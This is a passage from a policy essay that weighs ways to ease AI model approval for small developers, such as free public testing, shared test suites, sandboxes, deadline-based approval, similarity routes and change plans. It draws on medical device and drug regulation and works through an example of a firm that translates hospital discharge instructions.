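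Advice may still help small developers more than a lower fee. Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, studied 330 applications that companies withdrew from the EMA between 2006 and 2024. Doubts about whether the medicine worked made up a third of the agency's recorded comments and objections. A lower fee would not help a firm that has run the wrong study. AI developers would need advice even more because they have no settled standards to follow, but for the same reason the regulator might not know what to tell them.

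### Publicly funded and shared tests

A government institute could test small developers' models for free. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain already test leading models before release, and the British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In the earlier example of 200 models from small firms, the first screen and the five full reviews would cost a government $7 million a year.

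There is little evidence on how well free testing would work for small firms, since the institutes have mostly worked with large developers. A free service could also attract more applicants than it could handle. If an institute had enough staff for only four full reviews a year, the fifth applicant would wait months, and the delay might cost that firm more than paying for the tests. The institute should also be separate from the officials who decide on approval, because officials who ran the tests themselves might be slow to admit that they had missed something.

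Developers could also share tests. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and does not change any policy. One of its ideas is to let qualified outside bodies keep the test data and carry out parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If a set of medical test questions cost $500,000 to write and 50 developers split the cost equally, each would pay $10,000.

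The test questions would have to stay secret. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA is worried about public benchmarks partly because a model may have been trained on the questions. The body that kept the tests would also have to replace them as models began to answer nearly every question correctly, so it would need a steady income.

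### Sandboxes and automatic approval

The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox, where firms can develop and test AI systems under official supervision. Small firms get priority and usually pay nothing, and the public pays for the supervisors' time. Officials may not fine a participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith, but the firm remains liable for any harm it causes. Each participant leaves with a report that it can use as evidence of compliance.

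The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered than comparable firms did. Investors may have been reacting to the regulator's choice of firms, and the result doesn't show whether customers were safer.

The FDA has begun a similar experiment called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in this pilot can collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A small AI developer could use such a scheme to earn some money while it gathered evidence, but the first patients would take more risk than later ones.

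The law could also treat a model as approved if the regulator misses a deadline, as De Mooy proposes. This would cost the government almost nothing and could help small firms a great deal. For the earlier example firm, with $20 million in yearly revenue and an 80 per cent chance of approval, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was worth $2.6 million. A three-quarters discount on a $2.5 million fee would save the firm only $1.9 million.

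American drug law used to approve a drug automatically if the FDA didn't act on the application by a deadline. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring its application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass and the drug go on sale.

Kelsey's method also shows that a deadline does little to protect an applicant if officials can restart or stop the clock. The EMA's scientific committee has 210 days to assess a medicine, but in 2017 the successful small firms spent an average of a further 398 days with the clock stopped. A law could limit the number of pauses. When a decision was late, it could also grant automatic approval only to models that had passed a basic safety screen, and refund the fee for any other model.

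### Comparison with an approved model

Under a similarity route, like the FDA's 510(k) process, a developer would need less evidence if its model was similar enough to an approved one. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days for the 159 devices that used the 510(k) route and 372 days for the nine that were new types of device. Some of the difference may be due to the novelty of those nine devices rather than the route, but saving a similar amount of time would help a small AI developer a great deal. Shorter reviews would also give the regulator more time for unfamiliar models.

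The main danger is predicate creep, in which small differences between one product and the next add up. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that helps doctors work out where a cancer began. Its maker had compared it with software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, whose maker had compared that software with a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three use a computer to match samples against a database, but one product's ability to detect drugs is hardly evidence that another can identify a tumour.

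Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the chain of earlier devices behind the clearance of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. They found 50 devices in 15 product categories, including an operating table and a type of surgical gauze. They also describe a metal hip implant that combined features from three earlier devices. Each feature had a record of safe use, but nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination, and the implant shed particles and had to come off the market. A developer that merged the weights of several approved AI models could make the same mistake.

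Predicate creep could happen faster with foundation models than with medical devices, because leading developers replace their models within months. Among the AI medical devices authorised in 2024, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years.

It is less clear how much harm the 510(k) route does. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices with full approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices. But the FDA reserves full approval for the most dangerous devices, so this doesn't mean that lighter review is safer, and recall rates alone cannot show how much safety the lighter route gives up.

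As with open-weight models, an AI regulator could prevent much of this drift by using a fixed baseline, comparing each new version with the last one that went through full review. It could also require a new full review after a set number of versions, and reject comparisons with a model that its developer had withdrawn for safety reasons.

### Changes agreed in advance

A change plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, lets a developer update an approved product without a new review each time. In its original application, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It must then follow the agreed method.

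*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated program had to meet the same targets as the original for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developer had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in training and show that it worked no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

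Change plans are still uncommon. The first appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Almarie and colleagues found them in only 28 of the 168 AI devices from 2024. This may be partly because a developer has to predict its changes before it has sold anything. That would be even harder for foundation model developers, because a model's next version may have abilities that nobody planned.

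In its discussion paper, the FDA considers several levels of control over changes to generative AI. The maker might only have to keep internal records of some changes but would need permission before making others, and change plans could cover some of those in between. The FDA also asks what should happen when the developer of the underlying foundation model updates it. If a small firm uses the model through an API, its approved product could change without warning. The firm would need advance notice of updates or a right to keep using the old version.

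The paper's most useful idea for small firms may be the foundation model master file. The developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about the model, such as its training data and known failures. Firms that built products on the model could refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA mentions a "limited incentive to disclose". An approval law could solve this by making the file a condition of the foundation model's approval.

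The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical AI, strongly supports this, arguing that the cost of evidence before sale can bankrupt a company. It has an interest in easier approval, but its point about cash is sound, because a firm can pay for monitoring out of sales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them.

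None of this is policy yet, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The FDA told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, so nobody knows how well a change plan would work for one.

### Three routes for a medical translator

Suppose a firm with five employees fine-tunes an approved model to translate hospital discharge instructions from English into ten languages. A serious error is one that could hurt a patient, such as turning "twice a day" into "twice a week". The firm needs its own approval because the law requires approval for medical products and the foundation model's approval did not cover medical translation. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA's paper likewise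 describes an approach in which the agency would assess the finished product and "not the foundation model standing alone".

Under full review, the firm might have to show that fewer than 1 per cent of documents in each language contain a serious error. By the rule of three, it could do this by testing 300 documents per language and finding no serious errors. If two medical translators checked each of the 3,000 documents and each charged $50 per document, this would cost $300,000. A program with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would meet the standard but have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 documents without a serious error, so the firm would probably need a larger test that allowed a few such errors.

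The firm would also have to show that fine-tuning had not weakened the original model's safeguards. It might then run the program in a hospital for a few months without letting staff or patients use the translations, which the FDA's paper calls shadow deployment. Including documentation, the whole review might cost $1 million.

The similarity route would be open only if the regulator had already approved another medical translation program. The firm would have to show that its own program's rate of serious errors was less than one percentage point higher. If both programs made serious errors in 1 per cent of documents, a test of about 1,200 documents would usually be enough. The checking would cost $120,000 if a shared test suite included the approved program's results. However, the test would cover only 120 documents in each language, and the average could hide poor performance in one of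 them. If the program made serious errors in 5 per cent of Somali documents and 1 per cent of the rest, its average would be only 1.4 per cent.

A change plan would help only after the first approval. The plan might let the firm add training documents or move to a newer version of the foundation model, but not add an eleventh language. The firm would repeat the original tests for each update. An automated grader could check all 3,000 translations while people checked a sample of 300, which would cut the cost of human checking to $30,000. Under the approach in the FDA's paper, an automated grader should be as independent of the developer as a human expert.

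| | Full review | Similarity route | Change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm can use it | Always | When the regulator has approved a similar program | After the program's own approval |
| Accuracy | Below 1% serious errors in every language | Less than one point worse than the approved program | Original limits met, and no language worse than before |
| Safeguards | Full tests after fine-tuning | Main tests repeated | Main tests repeated for each update |
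| Hospital trial | Yes | Usually not | No, but monitoring continues |
| Illustrative cost | $1 million | $250,000 | $50,000 per update |

If the firm released a first version and four updates in a year, it would spend $5 million on full reviews. It would spend $2 million if the updates took the similarity route, and $1.2 million with a change plan. But the $1 million for the first review would be the hardest to raise, and a change plan would not reduce it.

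The foundation model's developer could help by including medical translation in its own change plan. The small firm could then run the agreed tests under the original approval. But the developer would have to accept some responsibility for another company's product, and it might charge a high price for that or refuse.

### Would users be less protected?

A mistranslated dose can harm a patient just as much when the translation comes from a small firm. Sandboxes, automatic approval and similarity routes are open to this objection because they can let a product reach users with less evidence behind it. Reduced fees, publicly funded tests and shared test suites avoid the problem by making the same evidence cheaper.

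Medical AI gives some reason for concern. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reported that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Neither finding is specific to small firms, and the link with recalls does not prove that more studies would have prevented them.

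One proposal is to base a developer's duties on the risk of its product, whatever the company's size. The FDA's paper takes this approach, rating products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low, and advice on adjusting an insulin dose rates high. On this scale, a program that translates appointment reminders could get a light review even if Google made it, but a five-person firm would need strong evidence for a program that translates dosing instructions.

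Size still matters in that small firms usually have fewer users. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies "that have fewer users". If 1 per cent of patients receive a translation with a serious error, that is 50 patients for a program that serves 5,000 and 50,000 for one that serves 5 million. The smaller program does much less harm in total, but each of its patients faces the same risk.

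A regulator could let a small firm start with less evidence if the firm limited the number of users, told them what evidence was missing and had someone check the output. In a hospital, for example, bilingual nurses could check translations. The firm would provide the remaining evidence as it grew. Limits based on user numbers would not work for a model that could help someone build a weapon.
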